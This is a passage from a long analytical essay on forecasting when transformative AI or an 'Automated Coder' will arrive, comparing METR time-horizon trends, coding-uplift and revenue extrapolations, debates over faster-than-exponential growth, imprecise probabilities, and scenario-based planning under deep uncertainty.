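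The people METR timed were also new to each task. When Kwa and colleagues had outside contractors make repairs to METR's own software, the contractors took between five and eighteen times as long as the staff who maintained it. The AI models' results fitted the contractors' times. An eight-hour horizon may therefore correspond to between half an hour and an hour and a half of work for an experienced insider. At four months per doubling, correcting for this would make the forecast date 9 to 17 months later.

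Work that needs judgement is a bigger problem for the method. A computer can score the answers to all of METR's original tasks, and developers can train AI on such tasks by rewarding correct answers. The choice of a research direction can't be checked so quickly. METR's November tests included some work of this kind, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. An AI that replaces a company's whole engineering staff would need some of this judgement, and the doubling time for checkable tasks does not show how quickly AI will acquire it.

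### From a time horizon to a date

The simplest way to forecast when the Automated Coder will arrive is to choose the time horizon it would need and extend METR's trend until it reaches that horizon. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) starts this way but lets the trend's growth rate change. Growth slows if spending, chip production or the research workforce grows more slowly, and it speeds up as AI accelerates AI research and if each doubling of the horizon is easier than the one before.

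To include these effects, the model uses effective compute, a measure that counts better algorithms as extra hardware. It uses METR's data to estimate how much effective compute each doubling of the horizon takes, and therefore how much the Automated Coder would require. The model then forecasts when the leading company will have that much. It repeats the calculation many times with different inputs to produce a distribution of dates. Its developers acknowledge that only some of the inputs rest on data and that the others are intuitive guesses.

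Forecasters have to guess the required horizon, among other things. In the model behind AI 2027, Eli Lifland set it at ten years and his co-author Nikola Jurkovic at a month and a half. The gap is about six doublings, which would take a little over two years at the recent pace. According to AI Futures Project's spring 2026 update, Daniel Kokotajlo lowered the 80% horizon he required from three years to one because Opus 4.6 impressed him so much. He also cut his estimate of the current doubling time from 5.5 months to four.

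A rough calculation shows how much these changes move the date if the trend stays straight. Suppose that in February 2026 Opus 4.6 had an 80% horizon of 2.4 hours, a fifth of its 50% horizon. Reaching a working year, about 2,000 hours, would then take 9.7 doublings, and reaching three working years would take 11.3. Kokotajlo's old figures give a date in spring 2031, and his new ones give May 2029. Most of the change comes from the shorter doubling time, since lowering the requirement brings the date forward by only about six months. His published median after the update was mid 2028, which is earlier than the straight-line date because the trend bends upwards in his version of the model.

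### The dispute over faster-than-exponential growth

The upward bend has been the most disputed part of these forecasts since AI 2027. In mid-2025 a computational physicist who writes under the name titotal published a long critique of the model behind that scenario. The model gave about 40% of its weight to a curve on which each doubling of the horizon takes 10% less time than the last. On this curve, the time needed for n doublings is:

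T × (1 − 0.9^n) / 0.1

T is the length of the first doubling, which the authors put at 4.5 months. Ten doublings take 29 months, compared with 45 if each took as long as the first, and twenty take 40 months instead of 90. As n grows, 0.9^n approaches zero, so even an infinite number of doublings takes only 45 months. The curve therefore reaches an infinite horizon before the end of 2029, regardless of where it starts or what horizon the forecaster requires.

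This makes the forecast strangely insensitive to evidence. One reader changed the model's starting horizon from 15 minutes to 15 billionths of a second, a difference of about 36 doublings, which would take more than 13 years at a constant 4.5 months per doubling. The most likely arrival date was still mid-2026, although the median moved to 2035.

The authors expected such a curve for two main reasons. They thought the step from one-month to two-month projects was smaller than the step from one day to two, because someone who can run a project for a month already has most of the skills needed for a longer one. They also argued that an AI that beats people at tasks of every length should have no limit to its horizon, though they were unsure how much this mattered over the period they were forecasting. Kwa and colleagues also allow that a future AGI could in principle have an infinite horizon.

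Titotal argued that neither reason justified this particular curve or the 10% figure, which the model treated as certain. Titotal fitted two faster-than-exponential curves to METR's 11 data points, and they matched the past almost equally well. One projected an infinite horizon by 2030, and the other a horizon of a few months. The data were not enough to determine which was right. METR preferred the plain exponential.

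Some of titotal's other objections concerned errors. The model implied that AI had sped up research since 2022 by much more than the forecasters believed. A graph they had circulated as a rough picture of the forecast did not come from the model. The published method described fitting a curve to scores on a test of AI research skill, but the simulation used dates the forecasters had chosen by hand.

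Lifland read the critique before publication and accepted several points, but still disagreed with titotal about the method as a whole. He agreed that the graph did not represent the model and dropped an argument about delays in releasing models. His revised version put a range around the 10% and gave dates about two years later. The authors also pointed in their defense to a second model, which they preferred and which relied less on the curve. But titotal replied that this model still included a horizon forecast, followed by several delays whose lengths the authors had estimated directly. One of titotal's criticisms, that the write-up had left out an input, was wrong, and titotal withdrew it.

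Early measurements supported the critics. A discussion under *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) compared GPT-5, which had an 80% horizon of 25 minutes in August 2025, with the AI 2027 curve, which projected four hours by the end of that year.

The December 2025 model put full automation of coding three to five years later than the model it replaced. Most of the change came from a lower estimate of how much AI speeds up research before it can do all the coding. Users can now choose how much easier or harder each doubling is than the last. The authors' settings gave 2032 for a superhuman coder, a similar milestone to the Automated Coder. A reader who made every doubling equally hard got 2042 for the Automated Coder. This assumption, which is part of the model of how automation comes about, can therefore matter more than all the measurement errors in METR's data.

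By August 2026 Lifland and colleagues were looking for other methods. They wrote that time horizons had "huge weaknesses" as a guide to the Automated Coder. It is unclear what horizon such an AI would have, or whether any finite horizon would be enough. Informed people also disagree strongly about whether the trend will become faster than exponential, and their answers lead to very different dates.

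### Coding uplift

Lifland and colleagues' preferred alternative is coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers at leading companies. An uplift of 1 means no speed-up, and an uplift of 2 means that they get work done twice as fast. In the simplest version of the method, the gain above 1 doubles at a steady rate until it reaches the level of an Automated Coder:

months to arrival = d × log₂((A − 1) / (U − 1))

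U is the current uplift, A is the uplift at which the Automated Coder arrives, and d is the doubling time in months. Kokotajlo's middle estimates in mid-August 2026 were U = 2, A = 20 and d = 5. The gain, which is the uplift minus 1, has to grow from 1 to 19. That takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, so these estimates put the Automated Coder's arrival in May 2028. The other rows in the table change his inputs.

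| Uplift now | Doubling time of the gain | Uplift needed | Doublings | Arrival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5 months | 20 | 4.2 | May 2028 |
| 2 | 5 months | 32 | 5.0 | September 2028 |
| 2 | 10 months | 20 | 4.2 | March 2030 |
| 4 | 3.5 months | 20 | 2.7 | May 2027 |
| 1.04 | 5 months | 20 | 8.9 | April 2030 |

The choice of threshold matters less here than it did for time horizons. The full AI Futures Model uses 32, but the authors chose 20 because AI can complete some coding work even when it is less efficient than people. This choice changes the date by only four months.

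The starting point is harder to settle. An Anthropic staff survey in April 2026 gave an average uplift of 4x. A METR study found an uplift of between 1.04x and 1.2x, which METR thought was too low because people who expected AI to help them were less willing to take part. Kokotajlo also considered a private estimate of 1.7x for all AI research labour, and settled on 2x. The two ends of METR's range give dates almost a year apart, because a gain of 0.2 is five times a gain of 0.04.

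Anthropic's surveys are also the main evidence for the growth rate. They showed uplift rising from 1.25 to 4 in seven months, so the gain (the uplift above 1) grew twelvefold, doubling about every two months. Employees probably exaggerate how much AI helps them, but if they exaggerate the gain by the same factor each time, the doubling time is unaffected. Lifland and colleagues lengthened the doubling time to 3.5 months because Claude Mythos Preview, a model released during those seven months, was ahead of Anthropic's longer trend. Kokotajlo used five months, partly out of respect for colleagues who thought growth was slower.

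Starting uplifts from 1.04 to 4 give dates within three years of each other in the table, but this agreement is less reassuring than it looks because the inputs are linked. Someone who believes the true uplift is only 1.04 must think the surveys are badly wrong, and then has little reason to accept a doubling time based on them. With an uplift of 1.04 and a doubling time of ten months, the date is early 2034.

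The authors do not expect the steady doubling to last until full automation. In their full model, the share of coding tasks that AI can do rises slowly, then quickly, so the gain grows faster than exponentially near that point. They think this affects the date much less than the similar assumption about time horizons does, because only a few doublings are left.

### Revenue and the agreement between methods

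The third method uses the revenue of the leading AI developer. So far, revenue has grown about tenfold for every 15 points on Epoch AI's capabilities index, and Lifland and colleagues estimate that the index is now rising about 15 points a year. They extend this relation to the revenue they guess the leading company would have when the Automated Coder arrives. They expect revenue growth to slow to five- to sevenfold a year. At that rate, two people whose revenue guesses differ by a factor of ten get dates about 14 to 17 months apart.

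Revenue is easy to count but only loosely connected with coding. It also depends on profit margins and on how much computing power a company uses to serve customers. In 2025 the AI Futures Project tried a cruder version of the method, using the leading developers' combined revenue, which was then about $20 billion and growing 4.1-fold a year. If that growth continued, revenue would reach $100 trillion at the end of 2031. The group thought this extrapolation somewhat silly, because growth in every earlier fast-growing technology sector had levelled off, but still gave the result some weight.

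Kokotajlo made three estimates of when the Automated Coder would arrive, based on time horizons, uplift and revenue, and got nearly the same date each time. He had guessed the inputs without working out the dates they implied, so he took the agreement as some reason for more confidence. A separate comparison of real events with the AI 2027 scenario also gave a similar period. His argument has some force, because the three thresholds are in different units and guesses about them could easily have produced dates many years apart.

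The three methods are much less independent than three separate forecasts, however. Each one estimates how much effective compute the Automated Coder needs, but the same model then forecasts when that compute will be available, so an error in that model would affect all three dates. A slowdown in chip production, for example, would delay the date under every method.

The data overlap too, since an unusually good model can lengthen the measured horizon, speed up engineers and bring in customers all at once. The same people chose the inputs for each method. Lifland and colleagues say they tried not to look at the results while choosing but might still have favoured their existing views. Lifland had seen the output of the simple uplift model before setting his inputs for the full one.

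Agreement between methods also did not produce agreement between forecasters. The three authors combined the same methods, adjusted the results by judgement and published these dates for the Automated Coder in August 2026, assuming that development goes as fast as is technically possible:

| Forecaster | 10% chance by | 50% chance by | 90% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daniel Kokotajlo | January 2027 | November 2027 | April 2030 |
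| Brendan Halstead | January 2027 | January 2029 | January 2050 |
| Eli Lifland | June 2027 | January 2030 | October 2070 |

The August medians are a little over two years apart, but Lifland's 80% interval is about 43 years wide and Kokotajlo's only a little over three. Part of the difference comes from how far each trusts the model. Lifland added time for undiscovered mistakes and a possible shortage of training data. He had done the same with the AI 2027 model, moving its date from December 2028 to 2030, and later thought this was right. Halstead found his version of the model overconfident, so he cut its 70% chance of arrival by January 2030 to 60%. When a reader pointed out that Kokotajlo's and Lifland's forecasts had not drawn closer as the dates approached, Lifland agreed this was somewhat concerning.

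## The view that dates are very uncertain but still a matter of probability

Lifland and Kokotajlo used the same methods to forecast when the Automated Coder would arrive but reached very different results. Toby Ord thinks people should respond to such a gap by spreading their own probability over all the dates that informed people find credible, rather than by asking who is right, as most do. In his view, nobody knows when AI will transform the world, but a probability distribution can still express how uncertain they are.

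### Ord's case for broad timelines

Ord's essay *Broad Timelines*, which Forethought published in March 2026, starts from how much well-informed people disagree. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, said in early 2025 that AI smarter than almost all humans at almost everything would most likely arrive in 2026 or 2027. Ege Erdil, a co-founder of Epoch AI, had a median estimate of 2045 for the full automation of remote work. Anyone who gives a narrow range has to think it very unlikely that people whose estimates fall outside it see the matter more clearly, but Ord points out that if those people are equally good judges, they will see it more clearly half the time.

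Ord also argues that many of these people give wide ranges themselves. In early 2026 Kokotajlo, who is known for expecting AI soon, thought 2028 the most likely year for Top-Expert-Dominating AI, but gave it only a 27% chance of arriving by then. His median was 2030, and his 80% interval ran from 2027 to some time after 2050. His forecast gave a 28% chance of arrival during the current American presidential term, 35% during the next, 13% during the one after that and 24% later. Ord imagines a policy maker concluding that Kokotajlo has no idea when it will happen. He thinks this undersells the forecast but is still a better summary than "four years", which most people would take to mean three to five.

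This part of the argument has weakened since March. Kokotajlo had given the AI a 28% chance of arriving by January 2029. By November, he, Lifland and their colleagues put the chance that it would arrive before 2028 at 35–65%.

Ord defines transformative AI as AI that would double the rate of scientific progress and could take over the world if its goals were wrong. His own median date for its arrival is 2038, with an 80% interval of 3 to 100 years. He puts the chance that it arrives within five years at about one in five.

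With a distribution this wide, the expected date moves later as years pass without transformative AI. If it has not arrived by March 2031, Ord will have to remove the fifth of his probability that he had assigned to the first five years and rescale the rest. Based on a smooth curve through his published figures, his median would then be in the mid-2040s, about six years later than before.

Ord warns against two ways of misusing such a forecast. A minister who hears that many dates are credible may pick a convenient one. Ord compares this to a mayor who hears that the local volcano has a 20% chance of erupting next year and carries on as if it won't, because the experts also consider it credible that it won't erupt. The other mistake is to wait for the uncertainty to clear, which will probably happen only when the AI is already arriving.

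### Why any event can have a probability

Ord's approach needs a kind of probability that does not depend on counting similar cases. Frank Ramsey and Bruno de Finetti developed one between the world wars by treating probability as a person's degree of belief, measured by the bets they would accept. Suppose a ticket pays $1 if AGI arrives by 2030. Someone who would buy or sell it at 30 cents assigns a 30% probability to AGI arriving by then.

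These prices must be consistent with each other. If the same person also charges 60 cents for a ticket that pays $1 if AGI does *not* arrive by 2030, a rival can buy both tickets for 90 cents and collect $1 whatever happens. Philosophers call such a guaranteed loss a Dutch book. People avoid it only if their prices obey the rules of probability, one of which is that the chances of an event and its opposite add up to 100%.

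The American statistician Leonard Savage went further in 1954 by starting from choices in general. He assumed that a person can rank any two actions and that the ranking obeys a few rules. One rule is that if two actions would have the same result in some circumstance, that circumstance should not affect the choice between them. Savage proved that anyone who follows all the rules chooses as if they had given every event a single probability and every outcome a value, and picked the action with the highest average value.

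In principle, then, we can find anyone's probability for AGI by 2030 by offering them a choice of bets. One pays $100 if AGI arrives by 2030, and the other pays $100 if they draw a red ball from an urn of 100 balls. If they prefer the AGI bet when 10 balls are red and the urn when 30 are, their probability lies between 10% and 30%, and more offers will narrow it down. By this reasoning, Knight's manufacturer also has a probability that the larger factory will pay off, even with no similar factories to count.

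The theory requires each person's beliefs to be internally consistent, but it allows people to disagree. One forecaster can give AGI by 2030 a 3% chance and another 65% without either being open to a Dutch book. The theory therefore supports Ord's claim that everyone can have a distribution, but it does not make AI timelines a matter of risk, because risk also requires the probabilities to be known or agreed.

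### Ellsberg's urns

The best-known challenge to Savage is a thought experiment by Daniel Ellsberg, an American decision theorist. Econport, a teaching site for experimental economics, describes the usual version. An urn holds 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow in an unknown proportion. A player who bets on the right colour wins $100. Ellsberg offered two pairs of bets, first I or II, then III or IV:

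| Bet | Wins on | Chance of winning |
|---|---|---|
| I | Red | 1/3 |
| II | Black | Between 0 and 2/3 |
| III | Red or yellow | Between 1/3 and 1 |
| IV | Black or yellow | 2/3 |

Many people choose I over II and IV over III, because they know the odds of I and IV. No single set of probabilities fits both choices. Choosing I over II implies a belief that red is more likely than black. Choosing IV over III implies a belief that black or yellow is more likely than red or yellow, and since yellow appears on both sides, that black is more likely than red.

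*Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms* (Ellsberg, 1961) argued that these people are not making a mistake. They choose deliberately and follow a simple rule, but nobody can infer meaningful probabilities from their choices, even approximately. People might treat AI in the same way, for example by preferring a lottery with a 45% chance of winning both to a bet on AGI by 2040 and to a bet against it. Under Savage's rules, each bet would then have to have less than a 45% chance of winning, although the two chances must add up to 100%.

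Savage's defenders can reply that a player who tosses a fair coin to decide which side of the AGI bet to take has exactly a 50% chance of winning, whatever the truth about AI. Choosing the 45% lottery means accepting a lower chance. This is a good reply to a gambler who can take either side, but it is less convincing for a ministry that would suffer if AI came early and can't change that by tossing a coin.

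### A set of probabilities for "AGI by 2030"

Another response keeps probability but drops the demand for a single number. It represents a person's belief as a set of probability distributions, each of them consistent. Statisticians, psychologists and economists all use such models, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities*. A handbook chapter, also titled *Imprecise Probabilities*, describes the set as giving each claim a lowest and a highest probability. It also mentions picturing the set as a group of avatars, each with a definite opinion.

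The philosopher Isaac Levi thought that declining to give a single probability could be clear-headed. In a 1985 passage quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Imprecise Probabilities*, he says that an exact figure may be "unwarranted and arbitrary" on the available evidence. Declining for that reason is different from not having made up one's mind.

Forecasts from 2026 give a rough idea of what the set might contain for AGI by the end of 2030. The panel's figure below comes from drawing a smooth curve through its published dates and allowing for the 20% chance it gives to no AGI this century.

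| Forecast | Milestone | Chance by the end of 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| Forecasting Research Institute, median expert, May | AGI that is on sale and affordable | About 3% |
| Ord, March | Transformative AI | About 20% |
| Kokotajlo, early 2026 | Top-Expert-Dominating AI | About 50% |
| Lifland and colleagues, highest estimate, November | Top-Expert-Dominating AI | At least 65% |

A proper set would need to use one definition of AGI throughout, and some of the spread comes from the different milestones. But the range is consistent with a review by the careers charity 80,000 Hours. *Shrinking AGI timelines* finds that AGI before 2030 is within the range of expert opinion and that none of the forecasts is especially reliable.

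Ord is unsure of the date but gives a single chance for 2030, while someone who holds the set is unsure of the chance as well. They would buy the $1 ticket on AGI for less than 3 cents, sell it for more than 65, and decline to trade in between. No one can make a Dutch book against them, because the Dutch book argument assumes that a person buys and sells at the same price. Bradley, whose thesis defends sets of probabilities, criticises the use of Dutch book arguments and theorems like Savage's to show that a person must have a single probability.

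Using a set of probabilities has its own problems. The philosopher Adam Elga raised one that can be illustrated with the figures above. Suppose bet A wins $15 if AGI arrives by 2030 and loses $10 if it doesn't, while bet B wins $15 if it doesn't and loses $10 if it does. Bet A is worth taking if the chance of AGI by 2030 is above 40%, and bet B if the chance is below 60%, so anyone with a single probability will take at least one. Someone whose range is 3–65% might refuse A because the chance could be as low as 3%, then refuse B because it could be as high as 65%, even though taking both guarantees a $5 profit. They could avoid this by judging the two bets together, but real decisions about AI rarely come in such neat pairs. Chandler defends imprecise probabilities against Elga's argument.

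New evidence does not always narrow the range either. Suppose everyone agrees that some discovery is five times as likely if AGI is coming by 2030 as it is otherwise. The 3% then rises to 13% and the 65% to 90%, so the range widens. And if a cautious person includes every probability between 0% and 100% in the set, no such evidence will narrow it. To learn anything, people have to leave some distributions out, and they may disagree about which.

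### Whether "incalculable" is an argument

Some people think that even a range claims too much. In *Communicating effectively under Knightian norms* (2023), the AI researcher Richard Ngo considers how people with this view can talk usefully with those who put numbers on everything. He writes about the danger from AI rather than when it will arrive. He advises against very confident claims, because listeners start arguing about how much confidence anyone can justify instead of discussing AI. He says this derailed his own discussions with Eliezer Yudkowsky into the philosophy of science.

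As one reader of the post noticed, Ngo treated Knightian uncertainty as quantifiable. He took it to be the chance that one's model is wrong, and included it in his estimates. For example, a forecaster whose model gives a 60% chance of AGI by 2030 may be only 70% confident in the model, and think the chance would be 10% if the model is wrong. The combined estimate is 45% (0.7 × 60% + 0.3 × 10%). Doubt about the model moves the forecast only towards what the forecaster would believe if the model were wrong, so if that figure were also 60%, the forecast would not change.

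Another commenter would accept that a question is incalculable only with an argument specific to that question. In pinball, for example, small errors grow at each bounce, so even a superintelligence with one very precise measurement could not predict the ball beyond a certain number of bounces. This argument sets a limit and specifies the conditions under which it holds, so opponents can examine each step, which they cannot do with a bare claim that AI is too unpredictable for probabilities.

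The same commenter discussed a textbook example of something incalculable, the economic outlook for airlines in thirty years. A forecast that far ahead is wide but still informative. One can choose a figure that passenger miles will almost certainly stay below, and perhaps be 70% confident that the economy will have grown.

The other side replied that any number for unknown unknowns is a blind guess. On this view, unknown unknowns could undermine all hypotheses equally, so they don't change how the hypotheses rank, but they make it impossible to know how likely any of them is. That matters for actions, such as starting a war, that only near-certainty can justify. One participant raised a deeper doubt about whether a concept like AI "bootstrapping" itself to greater ability will turn out to mean anything useful. An opponent answered that one can at least tell when a model made of testable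 parts has failed.

The burden of proof seems to belong with those who claim that dates are incalculable. Nobody in the exchange made a pinball-style argument about AI, and AI developers' building plans and spending are clearly evidence about dates. But rejecting that claim for lack of support does not make any particular probability well founded.

### Precise numbers without an agreed model

Even a wide, modest-looking distribution contains exact claims. Since Ord's 80% interval begins three years out, he gives transformative AI a 10% chance of arriving by March 2029. That figure comes from a curve he drew, not from a model. The curve has the same general shape as other people's but is broader than Kokotajlo's. Someone else could follow all his advice about humility and arrive at 5% or 20%, depending on which forecasters they trusted and how they combined the forecasts.

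Ord's volcano analogy does not address this difficulty. Volcanologists have instruments and records of past eruptions, and they broadly agree on what causes eruptions, so a mayor can treat their 20% as a matter of risk. Ord's 20% for transformative AI within five years has no comparable support. A minister who hears both figures may reasonably assume that they are equally well supported.

Distributions that come from a model can also be wrong. In November 2026, Lifland and colleagues inferred from METR's estimates that AI was speeding up AI progress at Anthropic to 1.7 times its historical pace. Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of their model had put the chance of such a large speed-up by November below 4%. Events with a 4% chance do happen, but the forecasters concluded that their model had probably been wrong and began looking for the reason. In August, Lifland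 and Halstead had both given ranges more than twenty years wide for the arrival of the Automated Coder, but the model they used still gave too low a probability to the speed-up inferred in November.

The best defence of rough probabilities is that people have to act anyway. A mayor who refuses to estimate the chance of an eruption must still decide whether to move the residents, and leaving them where they are makes sense only if an eruption is unlikely enough. Stating a number lets other people see the assumption and argue with it. It can also show that people disagree less than they seem to. On Ord's distribution, AI may well transform the world within a few years but is more likely to take ten or twenty, so someone who stresses the first possibility need not disagree with someone who stresses the second.

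A plan often needs only a rough probability. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) puts the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 not far below 50%, without giving a more precise figure. He concludes that a plan is bad if it needs time beyond 2027, and also if it fails should AI take longer.

Ord makes a similar calculation about writing a book, which he thinks takes about five years to have an effect. If there is a 20% chance that transformative AI comes first, the book keeps 80% of the value it would otherwise have. The table's estimates for 2030 cover nearly the same period. At 3% the book would keep 97% of its value, and at 65% it would keep 35%. If the author's next-best project has its effect at once but is worth only a quarter as much, the book is the better choice at either figure, so the disagreement among forecasters doesn't affect the decision. If the quick project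 is worth half as much, the book is better at Ord's 20% but worse at 65%, so the author has to decide which estimate to believe before choosing.

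## The view that dates call for scenarios or lie in deep uncertainty

Some analysts think governments should plan for a range of AI timelines without settling on how likely each one is, because the forecasts are based on too little evidence to be treated as probabilities. Many planners already work this way. An army prepares for several possible wars without agreeing on the odds of any of them, and an engineer may design a sea wall for a range of sea levels.

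### Forecasts as material for scenarios

Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) make this case for RAND in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*. They reviewed surveys, prediction markets, compute models and trend lines about AGI, which they mostly define as AI that does most economically valuable work at least as well as people. They took no new measurements, and language models drafted most of the text, which the researchers then checked and revised.

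Sarma and colleagues mainly advise using forecasts to structure scenarios instead of planning around a single date. They would choose AI scenarios that are plausible, would matter a great deal and for which people are unprepared. American defence planners similarly prepare for a crisis over Taiwan or another attack like that of 11 September 2001, even if they think either is unlikely, because the consequences would be so large. Officials could then plan for AGI in 2028 without first deciding whether the chance is 10% or 50%.

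The paper also explains why officials make so little use of forecasts. A minister who hears that an event has a 20% chance of happening still does not know whether a particular policy would raise or lower that chance. The paper favours asking forecasters conditional questions instead, such as how the expected date would move if investment fell or governments signed an agreement.

To show what the scenarios might contain, they sort experts by their view of how AI develops:

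| Position | Main assumption | Implied date | Suggested response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scaling maximalist | Current methods are enough, with small improvements | AGI in the late 2020s or early 2030s | Urgent work on safety |
| Paradigm-shift advocate, nearer end | Current methods need some targeted inventions | AGI from the mid-2030s to the 2040s | Build capacity steadily |
| Paradigm-shift advocate, sceptical end | Current methods will hit fundamental limits | AGI in the 2050s or later | Govern narrow AI and avoid over-preparing |
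| Economic sceptic | AI may improve fast but changes the economy slowly | Economic transformation in the 2040s or later | Respond to effects on jobs as they appear |

These people disagree about what would bring about AGI as well as about the odds, so the table describes deep uncertainty more than scenario uncertainty. The table also leaves out a long stagnation in AI. Sarma and colleagues accept that this could happen, through tighter credit or a public backlash for example, but they assume that investment and progress will continue at some pace and do not develop the case. A government that planned only for the positions in the table would have no plan for a collapse in AI funding.

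### Which evidence deserves trust

Sarma and colleagues do not dismiss all the evidence equally. They rank the signals that people most often cite:

| Signal | Robustness | What it indicates | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute trends | High | The physical resources available for training | AI needs more than compute |
| Capital investment | High | Industry's belief in progress soon | Markets can be irrational |
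| Forecasts moving earlier | High | The direction of expert, market and model estimates | Definitions vary and the participants may be biased |
| Scaling laws continuing to hold | Medium | Whether more compute and data still improve models | New methods or measures could break the pattern |
| Specific dates | Low | Single estimates from various methods | No track record, and small changes to inputs matter a lot |
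| Economic forecasts | Low | Effects on output and jobs | Disciplines disagree, and nobody knows how fast AI will spread |

The ratings describe how consistent and independent each signal is, not how accurately it predicts a date. Compute can therefore rank high even though nobody knows how much of it AGI requires.

The most doubtful rating is the high one for forecasts moving earlier. Surveys, markets and models have all moved in that direction, but the people behind them follow the same news. Sarma and colleagues themselves warn that forecasters and AI companies share social networks and incentives, which can lead them into the same errors. Still, the shift had some basis in fact. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, found that most forecasts of the previous 18 months had been too slow.

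The paper also says the difference between AGI in 2027 and AGI in 2030 matters little in practice. That is hard to reconcile with its warning that many of the preparations it recommends would not be ready in time if the earliest forecasts are right, since three years is long enough to train a team of evaluators.

Specific dates rank low partly because outsiders have hardly tested the models that produce them. Nobody has systematically replicated Cotra's Biological Anchors model or Davidson's successor to it, or set out to make them fail. In climate science, by contrast, large groups of experts have developed the models over decades. Sarma and colleagues want funders to pay for replications, rival models built on different assumptions, and teams to look for conditions under which a forecast fails.

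Individuals have already done some of this checking and found real mistakes in DeepMind's scaling law and the AI 2027 model. But these checks were voluntary, and a forecast can influence policy for years before anyone checks it.

The AI tests used in forecasts have a similar problem. OpenAI paid for FrontierMath, a set of difficult mathematics problems, and had access to most of the problems and solutions. The mathematicians who contributed to it learned this only on the day OpenAI announced its o3 model's results.

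Sarma and colleagues also think the field may be in what the historian of science Thomas Kuhn called a pre-paradigmatic state, in which researchers do not agree on what counts as evidence, which questions to ask or how to interpret what they observe. If so, more data might not settle their disputes, which would last until somebody found a better way to frame the question.

The dispute over time horizons fits this description quite well, since researchers could not use the measurements to choose between the rival curves. Researchers do share standards on narrower questions, such as the constants in the scaling law. The standards they lack mostly concern how to get from a measurement to a milestone, and every date depends on that step.

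The philosopher Anandi Hattiangadi goes further and calls it baseless to claim that AI will probably become smarter than people by 2030. She argues that nobody can specify what operations a machine would carry out to build something smarter than us, because anyone who could would have built it already. Häggström (2026), in *Against radical skepticism about future technologies*, replies that this argument would have ruled out expecting any invention before somebody knew how to make it. A person can extend a trend line without knowing how to build the next machine, but does need some reason to think that the trend leads to AI smarter than people.

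### Normal technology

A well-known alternative to early dates does not use probabilities. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor compare AI to electricity and the internet. They distinguish between inventing new methods, developing products from them and deciding to adopt those products. Each happens at its own pace, and they expect AI to take decades to transform the economy.

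Narayanan and Kapoor describe what they consider the median outcome but have not tried to put numbers on it. Instead, they made predictions that would show whether AI is behaving like a normal technology. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), they stress that "normal" does not mean predictable. They want policymakers to be able to react quickly to effects nobody foresaw. They write that people at the start of the Industrial Revolution could usefully have thought about life in an industrial world but could not have predicted electricity or computers.

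Taken literally, a median outcome is itself a statement of probability. The essay gives no figure for how much faster things might go, though that matters a great deal to anyone planning for the next five years.

In a later conference talk, *What will be left for us to work on?* (Narayanan, 2026), Narayanan made explicit that he defends the framework "unless and until" some future break occurs, such as AI that repeatedly improves itself. He takes that possibility seriously, but thinks no milestone inside a laboratory will suddenly put everyone out of work.

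Narayanan's newest statement is a note about a chart Anthropic published in September 2026, showing how much of the company's research AI leads. Some readers took the chart as a sign of an approaching intelligence explosion. Narayanan answers that giving a task to AI, automating the task, automating a whole process and making faster progress are different achievements, and that none guarantees the next. He points to software engineering, where AI now writes nearly all the code at many companies. Teams release software somewhat faster, but they still need people, and it is still unclear how much users have gained.

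He therefore expects no sudden break even if AI can do every task in most office jobs. People would still do the work between the tasks, which is hard to specify but essential. This is quite a bold forecast, although it has no date or percentage. Lifland and his colleagues, by contrast, think AI has already sped up progress at Anthropic. The two sides have different models of how automation leads to progress, and measuring automation better would not be enough to show which model is right.

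Narayanan and Kapoor think a middle ground between their view and AI 2027 is hard to find. The two sides still wrote a joint essay, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (Kapoor, Narayanan and colleagues, 2025), while keeping their opposed forecasts.

### How one set of scenarios was made

Scenario writers need a way to choose a few futures from a very large number. CFG, a European think tank, documented how it chose the scenarios in *Advanced AI Possible Futures*, which it developed between August 2024 and April 2025.

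CFG's team began with 25 factors that might change important decisions about AI. They removed factors such as a global recession, which mainly acts through other factors, and job losses, which mainly follow from them. They defined the remaining nine precisely enough to answer yes or no to each. For example, "automated AI research" means that AI agents can speed up the whole research process at least threefold, and "clear front-runner" means that one developer is at least a year ahead of its competitors.

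Nine yes-or-no factors give 2^9, or 512, combinations. The team discarded those they considered inconsistent, implausible or irrelevant, working through pairs and triplets of factors instead of whole scenarios. They published four of their exclusions:

- **Front-runner:** unless there is an international agreement, one developer can't be a year ahead of everyone while America is less than a year ahead of China.
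- **Arms race:** America and China will not enter an all-out AI race unless AI can automate AI research.
- **Alignment:** if AI can't automate AI research, a failure to make very advanced AI share its developers' goals matters less.
- **Open models:** if powerful models are free to download, the scenario should include large-scale misuse.

These four exclusions alone reduce the 512 combinations to 210. The team then grouped the remaining combinations into about ten typical futures, a number they thought readers could manage.

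Only the first exclusion is close to a matter of logic. The second is a judgement about likelihood, and a reader could easily imagine two governments racing over AI that still needs human researchers. CFG left out the last combination, powerful open models without large-scale misuse, because it considered misuse more relevant to policy, not because it thought this combination unlikely. The share of scenarios that turn out badly is therefore not a probability. CFG acknowledges that people judge plausibility differently, and it asked outside experts to look for futures it had missed.

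### Choosing without agreed odds

Planners who have a list of futures still have to choose what to do. Kalra, Hallegatte and colleagues (2014) write in *Agreeing on Robust Decisions*, a World Bank paper, that most planners first agree on assumptions and then calculate the best option. This works badly when people disagree, because they can see that the assumptions determine the answer and so argue for the ones that favour their own project. For instance, a flood barrier for New Orleans would cost about $20 billion, but its benefits could range from $0.6 billion to $92 billion depending on the discount rate, the future frequency of storms and what counts as damage.

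Kalra and colleagues prefer the reverse order, in which planners first test every option under many different assumptions and then look for a decision they can all accept. They can compare options by regret, which is the difference between an option's result in some future and the best result any option would have produced in that future.

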